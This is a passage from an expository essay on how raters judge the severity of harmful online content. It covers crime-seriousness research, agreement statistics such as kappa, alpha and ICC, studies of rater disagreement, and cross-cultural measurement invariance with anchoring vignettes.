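where y is the seriousness and x the amount lost. The slope a shows how much money matters. If a is 0.3, for example, losing ten times as much makes the offence twice as serious, and if a is 0, the amount makes no difference.

Seriousness rose more steeply with the amount of money for theft than for robbery, and the money had no effect when the victim died. Changing the weights in an additive model can't account for this, because if a crime's seriousness is the sum of its parts, an extra $1,000 that makes a theft worse must also make a killing worse.

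The equations at first gave absurd results for the 162 offences, such as scoring a cheque fraud of about $150 as more serious than a rape. Gottfredson concluded that the students had imagined a typical loss when the description didn't mention one, so the equations were counting money twice. He estimated that they had assumed a loss of about $150 for a simple theft and $50 for a street robbery, which was close to the real averages. Raters of online content probably fill gaps too, for instance by guessing whether a threat is serious.

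Gottfredson gave each probation case six separate scores and did not allow them to be totaled. When an analysis required one number per case, he used the highest of the six. A content filter could likewise act on the category with the highest label. This avoids adding violence scores to sexual content scores, but it still assumes that a 3 in one category is worse than a 2 in another.

### What makes online harm worse

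Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) also asked people directly what they consider when they judge severity. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, they interviewed 40 experts, most of them in content moderation and policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. The participants lived in North America, Western Europe and South Asia. Each ranked 20 categories of content, with ties allowed, and explained their choices. The researchers grouped these explanations into several dimensions.

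| Dimension | Participants who raised it | Effect on severity |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 34 | Worse if the person harmed had no choice |
| Intent | 31 | Worse if deliberate, though some thought only the impact mattered |
| Scale | 26 | Worse with more victims, or more attackers on one person |
| Urgency | 22 | Worse if someone has to act quickly |
| Vulnerability | 22 | Worse against children, animals or marginalised groups |
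| Sphere | 14 | No agreement on whether public or private harm is worse |

Explicitness affects severity mainly through the medium. More than half of the participants thought images and video were worse than text, and one explained that people can stop reading but can't "unsee" a picture. Whether harm can be undone is not a separate dimension, although one participant worried that pictures of naked children would stay on the internet even if their parents had posted them innocently.

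A fixed formula would struggle to combine these dimensions. Intent tended to matter for mild outcomes such as nudity but much less for physical harm, so its weight depends on the rest of the case, as the weight of money does in Gottfredson's experiments. Most participants considered harm to individual children worse than coordinated attacks on many adults, although the attacks harm more people. People also disagree about whether public or private harm should get the higher score. One participant felt that victims of sexual blackmail were more isolated because it happened in private, while another said that public harassment kept her and many people she knew out of public spaces online.

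Some of the differences came from the participants' own lives. A former deputy sheriff ranked pornography as the most severe of the 20 categories because she associated it with violence, and nobody else ranked it as highly severe. Scheuerman and colleagues' framework records the reasons people give, and they say it isn't meant to rank or quantify particular harms. They did not test how well those reasons predict ratings of individual posts.

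### Using a composite anyway

A number can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single attribute. Couriers, for example, base a parcel's price on both size and weight. Similarly, a platform could combine explicitness, intent and vulnerability into one score to decide what moderators should see first. It could also remove anything rated 3 in any category, whether or not people find 3s in different categories equally bad.

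This is a good defence of a composite with a stated purpose and known weights, but it is much weaker when raters combine the features in their heads. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) labels song lyrics at three severity levels, and its criteria for the top level are explicit violence, named targets, graphic content or incitement. One rater might give the top label to a song because it insults a named person, while another might reserve that label for graphic violence. The label doesn't show which criterion the rater used. If raters labelled each feature separately, the project could combine the labels by a published rule and change the rule later without new ratings.

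Separate scores also have to be useful. Gottfredson could code all 351 of his probation cases on his six dimensions, whereas 37% did not fit Sellin and Wolfgang's single scale. But he did not yet have enough data to test whether the extra detail helped judge the results of probation.

A composite that works in one country may also fail in another. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research showing that the acceptability of sexualised nudity varies between cultures. Suppose one country's film board allows a fistfight from age 12 and a nude scene from 16, while another country's board does the reverse. Each board could give films a single age rating that suits its own audience, but no fixed weighting of sex and violence would reproduce both boards' ratings.

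## What agreement and disagreement between raters reveal

Labelling projects usually report how closely their raters agree. Both high and low agreement can mislead readers, who tend to treat them as signs of whether the severity scale works. Suppose rater A labels four items 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B labels the same items 0, 1, 2 and 3. They never give an item the same label, but they rank the items in the same order of severity.

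### What the coefficients count

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters choose the same label (pₒ) with how often they would do so by chance, given how often each of them uses each label (pₑ):

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A and B never chose the same label, so pₒ is 0. The labels 1, 2 and 3 each make up a quarter of each rater's answers, so the raters would match by chance in 3 × ¼ × ¼, or about 19%, of cases. Kappa is therefore −0.23, which means they agreed less often than expected by chance. In its basic form, kappa counts only exact matches as agreement, so a difference of one label lowers it as much as a difference of four.

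Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the differences into account:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared distance between labels that different raters gave to the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared distance between any two labels in the data. The analyst chooses how to measure distance. One option is ordinal distance, which is the number of answers that fall between two labels plus half the answers at each of the two. A and B together gave one 0, two 1s, two 2s, two 3s and one 4, so the distance from 1 to 2 is 2, from 0 to 1 it is 1.5, and from 0 to 4 it is 7. Dₒ is then 3.1, Dₑ is 11.6 and alpha is 0.73. These distances depend on which labels raters happened to use, so they don't show how far apart the levels are in severity.

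The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats the labels as numbers and splits their variance into three parts:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance arises when some raters give higher labels overall than others. For A and B, the item variance is 1.67, the rater variance is 0.5 and the residual is 0, which gives an ICC of 0.77. Another version of the ICC leaves out the rater variance, so it ignores differences in strictness.

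| Measure | Value for A and B |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal distances | 0.73 |
| ICC, counting differences in strictness | 0.77 |
| ICC, ignoring differences in strictness | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 |

The ICC also depends on how much the chosen items differ. If A had given 2, 3, 2 and 3, and B had given 1, 2, 1 and 2, they would still have been one label apart on every item, but the ICC would have dropped from 0.77 to 0.40.

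Low agreement therefore does not refute a common order, and high agreement does not establish a working scale either. If all raters graded comments by counting swear words, every agreement coefficient would be 1, but a politely worded call for a massacre would score 0 for severity. Raters can also agree on labels that don't work as separate steps on a scale, as the nine language models did on the Berkeley question about violence.

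### Four sources of disagreement

Among Mishra and colleagues' examples is an image that a model made from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". Of 35 crowd raters, one gave it a 0, four gave 1, fourteen gave 2, ten gave 3 and six gave 4. At least four things could produce such a spread:

- **Slips.** Some raters clicked the wrong label or weren't paying attention, and would answer differently if asked again.
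- **An ambiguous item.** The picture is hard to make out, so anybody might read it one way today and another way tomorrow.
- **Different thresholds.** Everyone sees the same injury, but some raters need more blood than others before they choose a 3.
- **Different orderings.** Some raters find an injured toe worse than a nude, and others find the nude worse.

Careless errors and ambiguous items make labels less precise but don't show that raters use different scales. Different thresholds for calling an item severe do show this, but an analyst can correct for them. A shared scale is impossible only when raters disagree about which items are more severe, because adjusting for a rater's strictness doesn't change how that rater ranks the items.

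Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) examined why raters disagreed about *ToxiREX*, a collection of Reddit threads in six languages. Three raters described what each toxic comment implied, such as whom it was about and whether it concerned that group's behaviour or its nature. The English raters' agreement on the kind of implication was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.06). The raters then reviewed 47 English comments, corrected their own errors and sorted the remaining disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

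One comment, for example, said that some people saw the earthquake in Turkey as God's punishment, and also criticised President Erdoğan. One rater recorded harm to Muslim Turks and another recorded Erdoğan's bad behaviour, and both were right. The sorting was probably generous, since the raters were judging their own disagreements and could see one another's answers. They also did not grade severity. But the exercise shows that we can tell little from a low kappa about why raters disagreed.

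### Designs that separate the sources

Sorting by hand takes too long for most projects. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical alternative, which borrows from the way survey researchers study errors in people's answers. In their model, the label that rater j gives item i on occasion t depends on five quantities:

labelᵢⱼₜ = f(μᵢ + δᵢⱼ, βᵢ, ρⱼ, σᵢⱼₜ)

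Here μᵢ is the meaning raters in general see in item i, and δᵢⱼ is how far rater j's lasting interpretation departs from it. βᵢ is the item's difficulty, ρⱼ is the rater's general tendency, such as strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise from tiredness or distraction.

The terms β, ρ and σ correspond roughly to ambiguous items, thresholds and slips. Only δ can lead raters to order items differently, but not every δ changes the order. A rater finds item 1 worse than item 2 if μ₁ + δ₁ is greater than μ₂ + δ₂. If δ is the same for both items, it cancels out, and the rater is just stricter or more lenient than others.

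A single round of labels often isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. In the table, two raters grade items X and Y, then grade them again weeks later.

| Source of disagreement | Rater A, first time → second time | Rater B, first time → second time |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | X 2, Y 3 → X 2, Y 3 | X 3, Y 2 → X 2, Y 3 |
| Ambiguous item (X) | X 1, Y 3 → X 4, Y 3 | X 4, Y 3 → X 1, Y 3 |
| Different thresholds | X 2, Y 3 → X 2, Y 3 | X 1, Y 2 → X 1, Y 2 |
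| Different orderings | X 2, Y 3 → X 2, Y 3 | X 3, Y 2 → X 3, Y 2 |

After the first round, a mistake looks the same as a different ordering. Only the repeat ratings distinguish B's mistake in one case from B's settled view in the other. The raters also have to rate some of the same items, as they do in the Berkeley data. Statisticians call the design crossed when all the raters grade the same items.

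With many items, an analyst can compare the correlation between different raters' labels with the correlation between the same rater's labels on two occasions. Suppose differences between items contribute a variance of 1.0, raters' lasting views of particular items contribute 0.4, and noise contributes 0.3. Two raters' labels then correlate at 1.0 / 1.7, or 0.59, while one rater's two sets of labels correlate at 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82. If there were no lasting differences of view and the noise were 0.7, both correlations would be 0.59. Raters' thresholds affect neither correlation, because adding a constant to one rater's labels doesn't change it. However, raters may remember their first answers, which makes their views look more settled than they are.

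Chew and colleagues tried their approach on a dataset about logic rather than harm. Four raters had decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the same raters judged whether all these explanations made sense, including their own. Their judgments offer two more ways to look for mistakes and differences of view. Raters can reject their own earlier reasoning, and some pairs of raters may accept each other's reasoning more readily than other pairs do.

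Raters accepted about 90% of explanations in a typical case. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance that the model attributes to items and raters.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How readily the judge accepts explanations | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 | 1% |

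Chew and colleagues conclude that raters had their own coherent interpretations and that a single correct label describes the task poorly. The figures support this only weakly. The largest component is how strict the judges were, which is a difference in thresholds. Only the pairings suggest differences of view, and they include the four cases in which people judged their own explanations and may have favored them. Chew and colleagues caution that two raters can also agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

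Their data can't measure slips well either, because their two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same original answer, not two separate attempts at the task. They recommend that future projects collect repeated judgments from raters who all see the same items, and record details such as expertise and time spent.

### One hundred raters on the same prompts

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, used a crossed design without repetition, in which 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts to an AI assistant from 0 to 100 for potential harm. To fix the ends of the scale, the researchers told raters that a question about the weather in Seattle was a 0 and a question about how to traffic children across borders was a 100. A language model had written versions of many requests at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones.

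They then used regression to see what predicted the ratings.

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the kind of harm | 27% |
| Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of those traits | 7% |

Raters who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more frequently tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. A rater's traits, alone or combined, are the same for every prompt, so in these models they can shift the person's thresholds, raising or lowering all of their ratings, but can't change which prompt the person finds worse.

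Raters' traits would have to interact with features of the prompts to produce different orderings. Li and colleagues found such interactions, but they were small. For instance, the weight people gave to harm to children varied with their politics, ethnicity and sexual orientation. People with the same recorded traits can still differ a great deal, so the small interactions don't mean that nearly all the raters ordered the prompts the same way.

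Another of their tests examined individual differences more directly. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.254 when the model had seen the group's average ratings instead. So people have consistent rating habits that carry over from one prompt to another, at least within a session of about an hour. Some or all of the improvement could come from learning how strict the person is. To find out, one could adjust the group's average for each prompt to match the person's strictness and check whether GPT-4.1 still predicts more accurately than the adjusted average.

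Raters disagreed most about prompts that the language model had written to be moderately to highly harmful (levels 0.4 to 0.8). One example asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. People may well have different values about such requests, but a scale with fixed ends would produce a similar pattern even if everyone ranked the prompts in the same order. Strict and lenient raters have little room to differ near 0 or 100, as in the earlier Rasch example. The figures for the ends of the scale are also uncertain, since the researchers aimed to take only about 1% of the prompts from each extreme level.

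### Where offensive becomes hateful

For HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts, three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in HateXplain's training set. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, raters split only between hateful and offensive on 42.6%, so all three thought that something was wrong with the post.

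Muhumuza and colleagues argue that disagreement is concentrated at this boundary because people have different thresholds for hate. They show that raters disagreed on 68% of posts labelled offensive, 51% of those labelled hateful and 36% of those labelled normal. This is weak evidence, because the offensive category lies between the other two and raters can depart from it in either direction. A comparison with chance is more convincing. Of the disputed posts, 42.6% split between hateful and offensive alone, compared with about 18% if three raters had picked labels at random in roughly the overall proportions. Still, at least one rater labelled the post normal in most disputed cases (57.4%).

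The words that raters highlighted help to rule out carelessness as the main cause of disagreement. For posts that raters split between hateful and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues took each pair of raters and divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. If carelessness were the main cause, the overlap should have been lower when the labels differed. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

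But raters may highlight the same slur because it is the most noticeable word in a short post, without reading the rest in the same way. The overlap also can't show whether raters differ in their thresholds or in how they rank severity. A rater who finds racist slurs worse than sexist ones could highlight the same words in every post as a rater who finds the opposite. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters per post they can't even separate differences in threshold from noise. More than 100 workers labelled at least 50 posts each in the training set, so a researcher could estimate each worker's threshold and check whether the remaining disagreements follow a pattern.

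They suggest replacing the division between hateful and offensive with a graded scale, for example from 1 to 5, and predict that raters would then disagree less at the boundary. Whether they would depends on how disagreement is measured. Two raters who now choose "hateful" and "offensive" might choose 4 and 3, which would count as a small difference under alpha with ordinal distances. But five levels have four boundaries instead of two, so exact matches would probably become rarer. Majority voting, which produced the final labels in HateXplain, would also have to settle more close splits.

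### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first practised with a rubric for 90 minutes, then rated each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. The table shows five of these factors.

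| Factor | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

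The intraclass correlation (ICC) was below 0.40, a common cutoff for poor reliability, on all eight factors. An ICC of 0.19 means that differences between the answers account for only 19% of the variance in individual ratings of severity. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the ICC to 0.41, even though the psychiatrists would not agree any more than before.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha on boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist gave a high rating, the others gave low ones. Alpha can turn negative because raters rank answers in opposite orders, as this interpretation seems to imply, or because they have very different thresholds. If psychiatrist A had given a 4 to all 360 answers and psychiatrist C had given a 2 to all of them, alpha would be almost −1, although neither would have ranked any answer above another. The real ratings look rather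 like this. C gave a 2 on boundaries to 92% of the answers, including 163 of the 170 that A had rated 4.

The interviews after the study explain this difference. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues regard these as legitimate clinical philosophies that more training or discussion could not reconcile. The rubric may also have contributed. Level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires a "Clear role statement", so an answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious level. If the project assigned a level to such answers, A and C could both apply that rule.

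Jafari and colleagues' rubric implies that rater C was the most lenient of the three on harm, because C gave high scores and a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm". They instead say that the high scores show C saw the most danger in the answers. C was also the strictest on boundaries and empathy, so a single threshold per rater across all eight factors would describe C badly. Gottfredson's students could similarly be strict about vice and lenient about violence.

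The high averages also help explain the low ICC for severity. Most answers were rated close to harmless, so they differed little in severity, and small disagreements had a large effect on the ICC. The same psychiatrists might agree much better on a set that included truly dangerous advice. That wouldn't help a developer who needs to compare mostly safe answers, but it means the low ICC doesn't prove that psychiatrists lack a shared ranking of harm.

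Disagreement was somewhat greater on some of the most serious topics. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but small for a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different tolerances for risk. They can't tell how much of it came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once. The study shows that experts can disagree badly after training, but it can't show how common this is because it included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

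### Measuring raters without a common scale

Mishra and colleagues designed two measures of what they call responsiveness to severity, which compare crowd raters' labels with a safe-or-unsafe reference. Neither requires a rating of 3 to mean the same thing to every rater.

The first is monotonic precision area, which measures whether each step up the scale makes a violation more likely. It uses each label's precision, the share of items with exactly that label that are unsafe according to the reference. For each label and each label below it, the metric takes the higher label's precision and subtracts the highest precision found at or below the lower label. A label therefore reduces the total if its precision is less than that of a lower label. The score is the sum of these differences divided by the largest possible sum (6 for five labels), or 0 if the sum is negative.

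| Share of items that are unsafe at labels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score |
|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.67 |
| 10%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 90% | 0.53 |
| 10%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 90% | 0.40 |

All three raters separate the extremes equally well. The second rater's distinctions among 1, 2 and 3 add no information, and the third rater uses those labels in the wrong order.

The other measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item got a higher label than a randomly chosen safe one. For each label, the calculation multiplies the share of unsafe items with that label by the share of safe items with a lower one, then adds up the results. Ties count as failures, so a rater who picked each of the five labels with equal probability would score 0.4 rather than 0.5.

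Neither measure penalises raters merely for using different thresholds. If the reference marks only the last two of the four items at the start of this section as unsafe, raters A and B both get 0.67 on the first measure and 1 on the second, although they never gave an item the same label. They miss a perfect score on the first measure because each left one label unused. Penalising unused labels is debatable. It exposes people who only ever answer 0 or 4, but it also lowers the score of a rater who saw nothing that deserved a 0.

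Mishra and colleagues used simulated raters to show why they wanted a new measure, the monotonic precision area. Some of these raters gave a 0 to everything below a certain severity and a random label from 1 to 4 to everything above it. Standard ranking measures barely changed, because severe items still got higher labels than mild ones, but the monotonic precision area dropped sharply.

For the image set that includes the man under red paint, each ethnic group's label is the most common one within that group. The table shows the monotonic precision area for each type of violation, with the trained raters' verdicts as the reference.

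| Group | Sexual | Violent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Scores differ more by type of violation than by rater group. Even the lowest group score for sexual images is higher than any group's score for violence or bias. The order of the groups also changes with the type of violation. Latinx raters have the lowest score for sexual images but the second highest for violence. The groups differ less in their chance of rating an unsafe image above a safe one, which ranges from 0.62 to 0.66 for sexual images, 0.50 to 0.55 for violence and 0.48 to 0.54 for bias.

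Mishra and colleagues also applied the measures to 107,620 online comments that American researchers had collected to study toxicity. This time, the other crowd raters provided the reference. Groups to whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower monotonic precision, while people aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. The comments came from websites that young people use most, so this age group may have understood the slang better.

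When a group scores low against the crowd, its members may order comments differently, miss allusions, or answer carelessly. The measures can't distinguish these causes because they use one set of labels, with no repeat ratings. They also assume a single severity dimension. If every rater's perception strictly rose with it, all raters would order the comments the same way, apart from noise. Mishra and colleagues recommend inspecting the items on which a group differs from the reference before deciding whether to keep its labels, and warn against using low scores to exclude groups.

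## What it means for a scale to be the same in two cultures

Suppose raters in country A give an image an average severity label of 1.0, and raters in country B give it 2.0. Raters in B may find the image worse. Or they may find it no worse than raters in A do but choose higher labels because their thresholds are lower. The two groups may also have answered different questions, for instance because a translator translated "harmful" with a word closer to "indecent".

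A simple formula shows why the averages fit all three explanations. Let θ be the severity that raters perceive, λ how much their label rises with each unit of severity, and ν the label they give at a severity of zero:

average label = ν + λθ

If ν is 0, λ is 1 and θ is 1 in country A, the average there is 1.0. Several combinations of ν, λ and θ would give country B an average of 2.0.

| What differs in country B | Average label |
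|---|---|
| Raters find the image worse (θ = 2) | 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Raters give every image a label one higher (ν = 1) | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Raters' labels rise twice as fast with severity (λ = 2) | 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |
| The question is about indecency, and the image's indecency is 2 | 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |

More raters would make both averages more precise but wouldn't help decide between these rows. An outside measure sometimes can. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on health in India. People in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical facilities are poor, report the least. Life expectancy shows that the reports are a bad guide to health. Perceived severity has no such outside measure, so researchers have to look for evidence in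 the labels themselves.

### Structure, differences and levels

A scale has measurement invariance if raters who perceive the same severity give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. Testing this requires several questions about the same content, each with its own intercept ν and loading λ. The usual test has three levels, and each adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
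|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Structure, such as whether raters in both countries separate gore from hostility |
| Metric, or weak | λ for each question | Differences, such as whether two images are further apart in B than in A |
| Scalar, or strong | ν for each question | Levels, such as the averages of 1.0 and 2.0 |

A second image has a severity of 2 and gets a 2 in country A. If raters in B give every image a label one higher, it gets a 3 there. The two images are one label apart in both countries, so differences are comparable even though levels are not. If labels rise twice as fast with severity in B as in A, the second image gets a 4, and differences are not comparable either.

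Researchers first fit the model with separate values for each country, then force the λs to be equal, then the νs, and check whether the fit gets significantly worse. *A Meeting Report*, an account of a conference the OECD hosted in 2018, says the fit very often does get significantly worse in large international surveys. Some of these failures may not matter much in practice, because a test with tens of thousands of respondents picks up tiny differences.

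Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, looked at the size of the differences instead. They placed 1.14 million people on shared political scales using questions that the surveys had in common. Then they refitted each scale within five regions of the world and correlated the questions' discriminations, which correspond to λ, between regions. The median correlation was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment, 0.57 for economic views and only 0.28 for social liberalism, which is probably the closest of these to judgements of sexual content. For social liberalism, Ibrahim and colleagues treat countries' positions as a ranking, not as measurements. This is a practical compromise, since unequal λs can change the ranking too.

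They also found that "left" means different things in different countries. Americans who call themselves left-wing tend to be socially liberal (a correlation of 0.51), but in Slovakia the correlation is slightly negative (−0.20) because "left" still brings the communist regime to mind.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) applied the test to hate speech. The researchers showed 170 people one hateful and one neutral social media post, with statements such as "This post encourages violence." Their final model grouped 13 statements into five factors, including violence, fear of particular groups and groundless accusation. They then compared the 143 raters aged 18 to 33 with the 27 who were older.

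| Restriction added | Increase in misfit (chi-squared) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal λ | 8.8 | 0.36 |
| Equal ν | 4.4 | 0.82 |
| Equal error variances | 44.0 | 0.00003 |

Only the last restriction, strict invariance, failed, mainly because of the statements about violence and groundless accusation. Sang and Stanton conclude that older raters have different beliefs about such content. But unequal error variances mean only that one group's answers scatter more widely around the model's predictions. The restrictions that matter for comparing averages held, although with 27 older raters the test would have detected only large differences.

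Sang and Stanton also split the raters into high and low scorers on five personality traits, and strict invariance failed for each trait. When they compared more and less conscientious raters on violence, equal νs also failed, though narrowly (p = 0.047). With so many tests, chance could easily produce such a result.

### Why every test needs an anchor

In education, a test question shows differential functioning if equally able pupils from two groups have different chances of getting it right. A question about harmful content shows differential functioning if raters from two countries perceive the same severity but answer differently on average.

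Suppose raters answer four questions about the same images, and λ is 1 for all four questions. Country B's averages are 1 point higher than Country A's for disrespect, insult and humiliation, and 2 points higher for violence. To find out which question works differently in the two countries, an analyst has to assume that some of the questions, called anchors, work the same way in both.

| Anchors | How much worse B finds the images | Differential functioning |
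|---|---|---|
| Disrespect, insult, humiliation | 1 | Violence +1 |
| Violence | 2 | The other three −1 each |
| None, but severity assumed equal | 0 | Violence +2, the other three +1 each |

All three rows predict the same answers. Most analysts would choose the first, because it requires only one faulty question instead of three or four, but most of the questions could be faulty. Tests of scalar invariance have the same limitation. If every ν is higher in one country by the same amount, the model attributes the whole difference to severity and the test passes.

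King and colleagues describe two common ways to choose anchor questions and consider both circular. Experts can pick questions that they believe are free of differential functioning, but the method doesn't establish how they know. Analysts can instead compare each question with the average of the others, but then they treat a question as sound when it is part of the average and as suspect when it is being tested. Questions about visible facts, such as whether a picture shows blood, are probably the safest anchors for harmful content.

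### Comments about the rater's own group

Raters, like questions, can function differently. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the Berkeley hate speech data to ask whether raters' thresholds depend on whom a comment targets. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people. They kept the difficulties of the ten questions the same in both fits, so all ten served as anchors. For each of 4,276 raters who had judged both kinds of comment, they subtracted the threshold for comments about Black people from the threshold for comments about white people.

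The median difference was 0.35 logits for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. Sachdeva and colleagues convert these differences into odds. If two comments differ only in their target, a typical Black rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers are 1.42 times as high when the target is Black. A typical white rater's odds are 0.97 times as high.

The zero point of these differences is arbitrary, because the Rasch model uses only the difference between severity and threshold. The gap of 0.38 logits between the two groups doesn't depend on the zero point, and it would turn a 50% chance of the higher answer into 59%. The gap is between the groups' medians, and both groups included raters who leaned each way. Most individual raters showed no significant lean, but on average each had judged no more than about six comments about Black or white people, too few to detect a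 small lean.

In another model with eight racial groups, raters generally gave higher ratings to comments about their own group. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latinx raters, even though there was plenty of data on them.

We can't tell from the model whether Black raters have a lower threshold for comments about Black people or see more in those comments, such as an allusion that others miss, because both would produce the same answers. For one abusive comment to a Black woman, Black raters gave higher answers than white raters on disrespect, insult, humiliation and hate speech, but the two groups agreed on violence. A lower threshold should have raised the answers on violence too, unless nearly everyone chose the lowest answer, which seems likely for an insult without a threat.

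### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed a way to measure differences in thresholds and correct for them. In one of their surveys, people rate how much influence they have over the government, from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say". They then answer the same question about five invented people who lack clean drinking water, each described in a short "anchoring vignette". Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win, whereas Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Everyone reads the same description of Moses, so if people rate his influence differently, they are probably using the labels differently.

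The simplest correction uses only where a person's rating of themselves falls among their ratings of the vignettes. Someone who rates themselves 3 and Moses 2 ranks above Moses, while someone who rates themselves 3 and Moses 4 ranks below him. According to *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, citizens of a nondemocratic state had rated their political influence higher than citizens of a democracy rated theirs, and King and colleagues used this method to show that the difference was spurious.

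For severity labels, reference images could replace the invented people. Suppose raters in country A give two reference images a 1 and a 3, and raters in country B give them a 2 and a 4. The disputed image, which averages 1.0 in A and 2.0 in B, then matches the milder reference image in both countries, so only the thresholds differ. If raters in B also give the reference images a 1 and a 3, the disputed image falls between them in B, and raters there do find it worse than raters in A do.

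The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the same thresholds to rate themselves as they use to rate the vignettes. It fails if, for example, people who feel inferior to the characters demand more of themselves before they answer "A lot of say". Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives a given vignette at the same level of the same attribute, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think of influence through elections and others through personal connections.

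*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) tested both assumptions with people aged 50 and over in four African and four Asian countries. Participants rated their own mobility or cognition and that of five invented people. Both assumptions failed between countries, so Hirve and colleagues concluded that the vignettes could not correct the ratings. Within countries, vignette equivalence held at most of the African sites but failed at most of the Asian ones.

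Average ratings still put the vignettes in the intended order at every site for mobility, and with only a few exceptions for cognition. The distances between vignettes varied more. On a five-point scale, the third and fourth mobility vignettes were 0.38 points apart in Ghana and 0.88 in Bangladesh. Thresholds also affect these gaps, so Hirve and colleagues used a model that estimates thresholds separately.

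*Slipping anchor?* (2011) rejects both assumptions, vignette equivalence and response consistency, even within one country, among older people in England. Its test of vignette equivalence checks whether the perceived distance between two vignettes varies systematically across people. If one group finds every vignette worse by the same amount, the distances don't change and the test can't detect the difference, just as with anchor questions. Response consistency can be tested only with objective measures. Hirve and colleagues had tests of walking speed, grip strength and memory for three of their sites, but nobody has a comparable measure for the severity of a racist joke.

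Some researchers have tried to improve the vignettes. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* uses general descriptions of fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life, because descriptions of particular diseases are more likely to break the assumptions. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, replaced the text with pictures.

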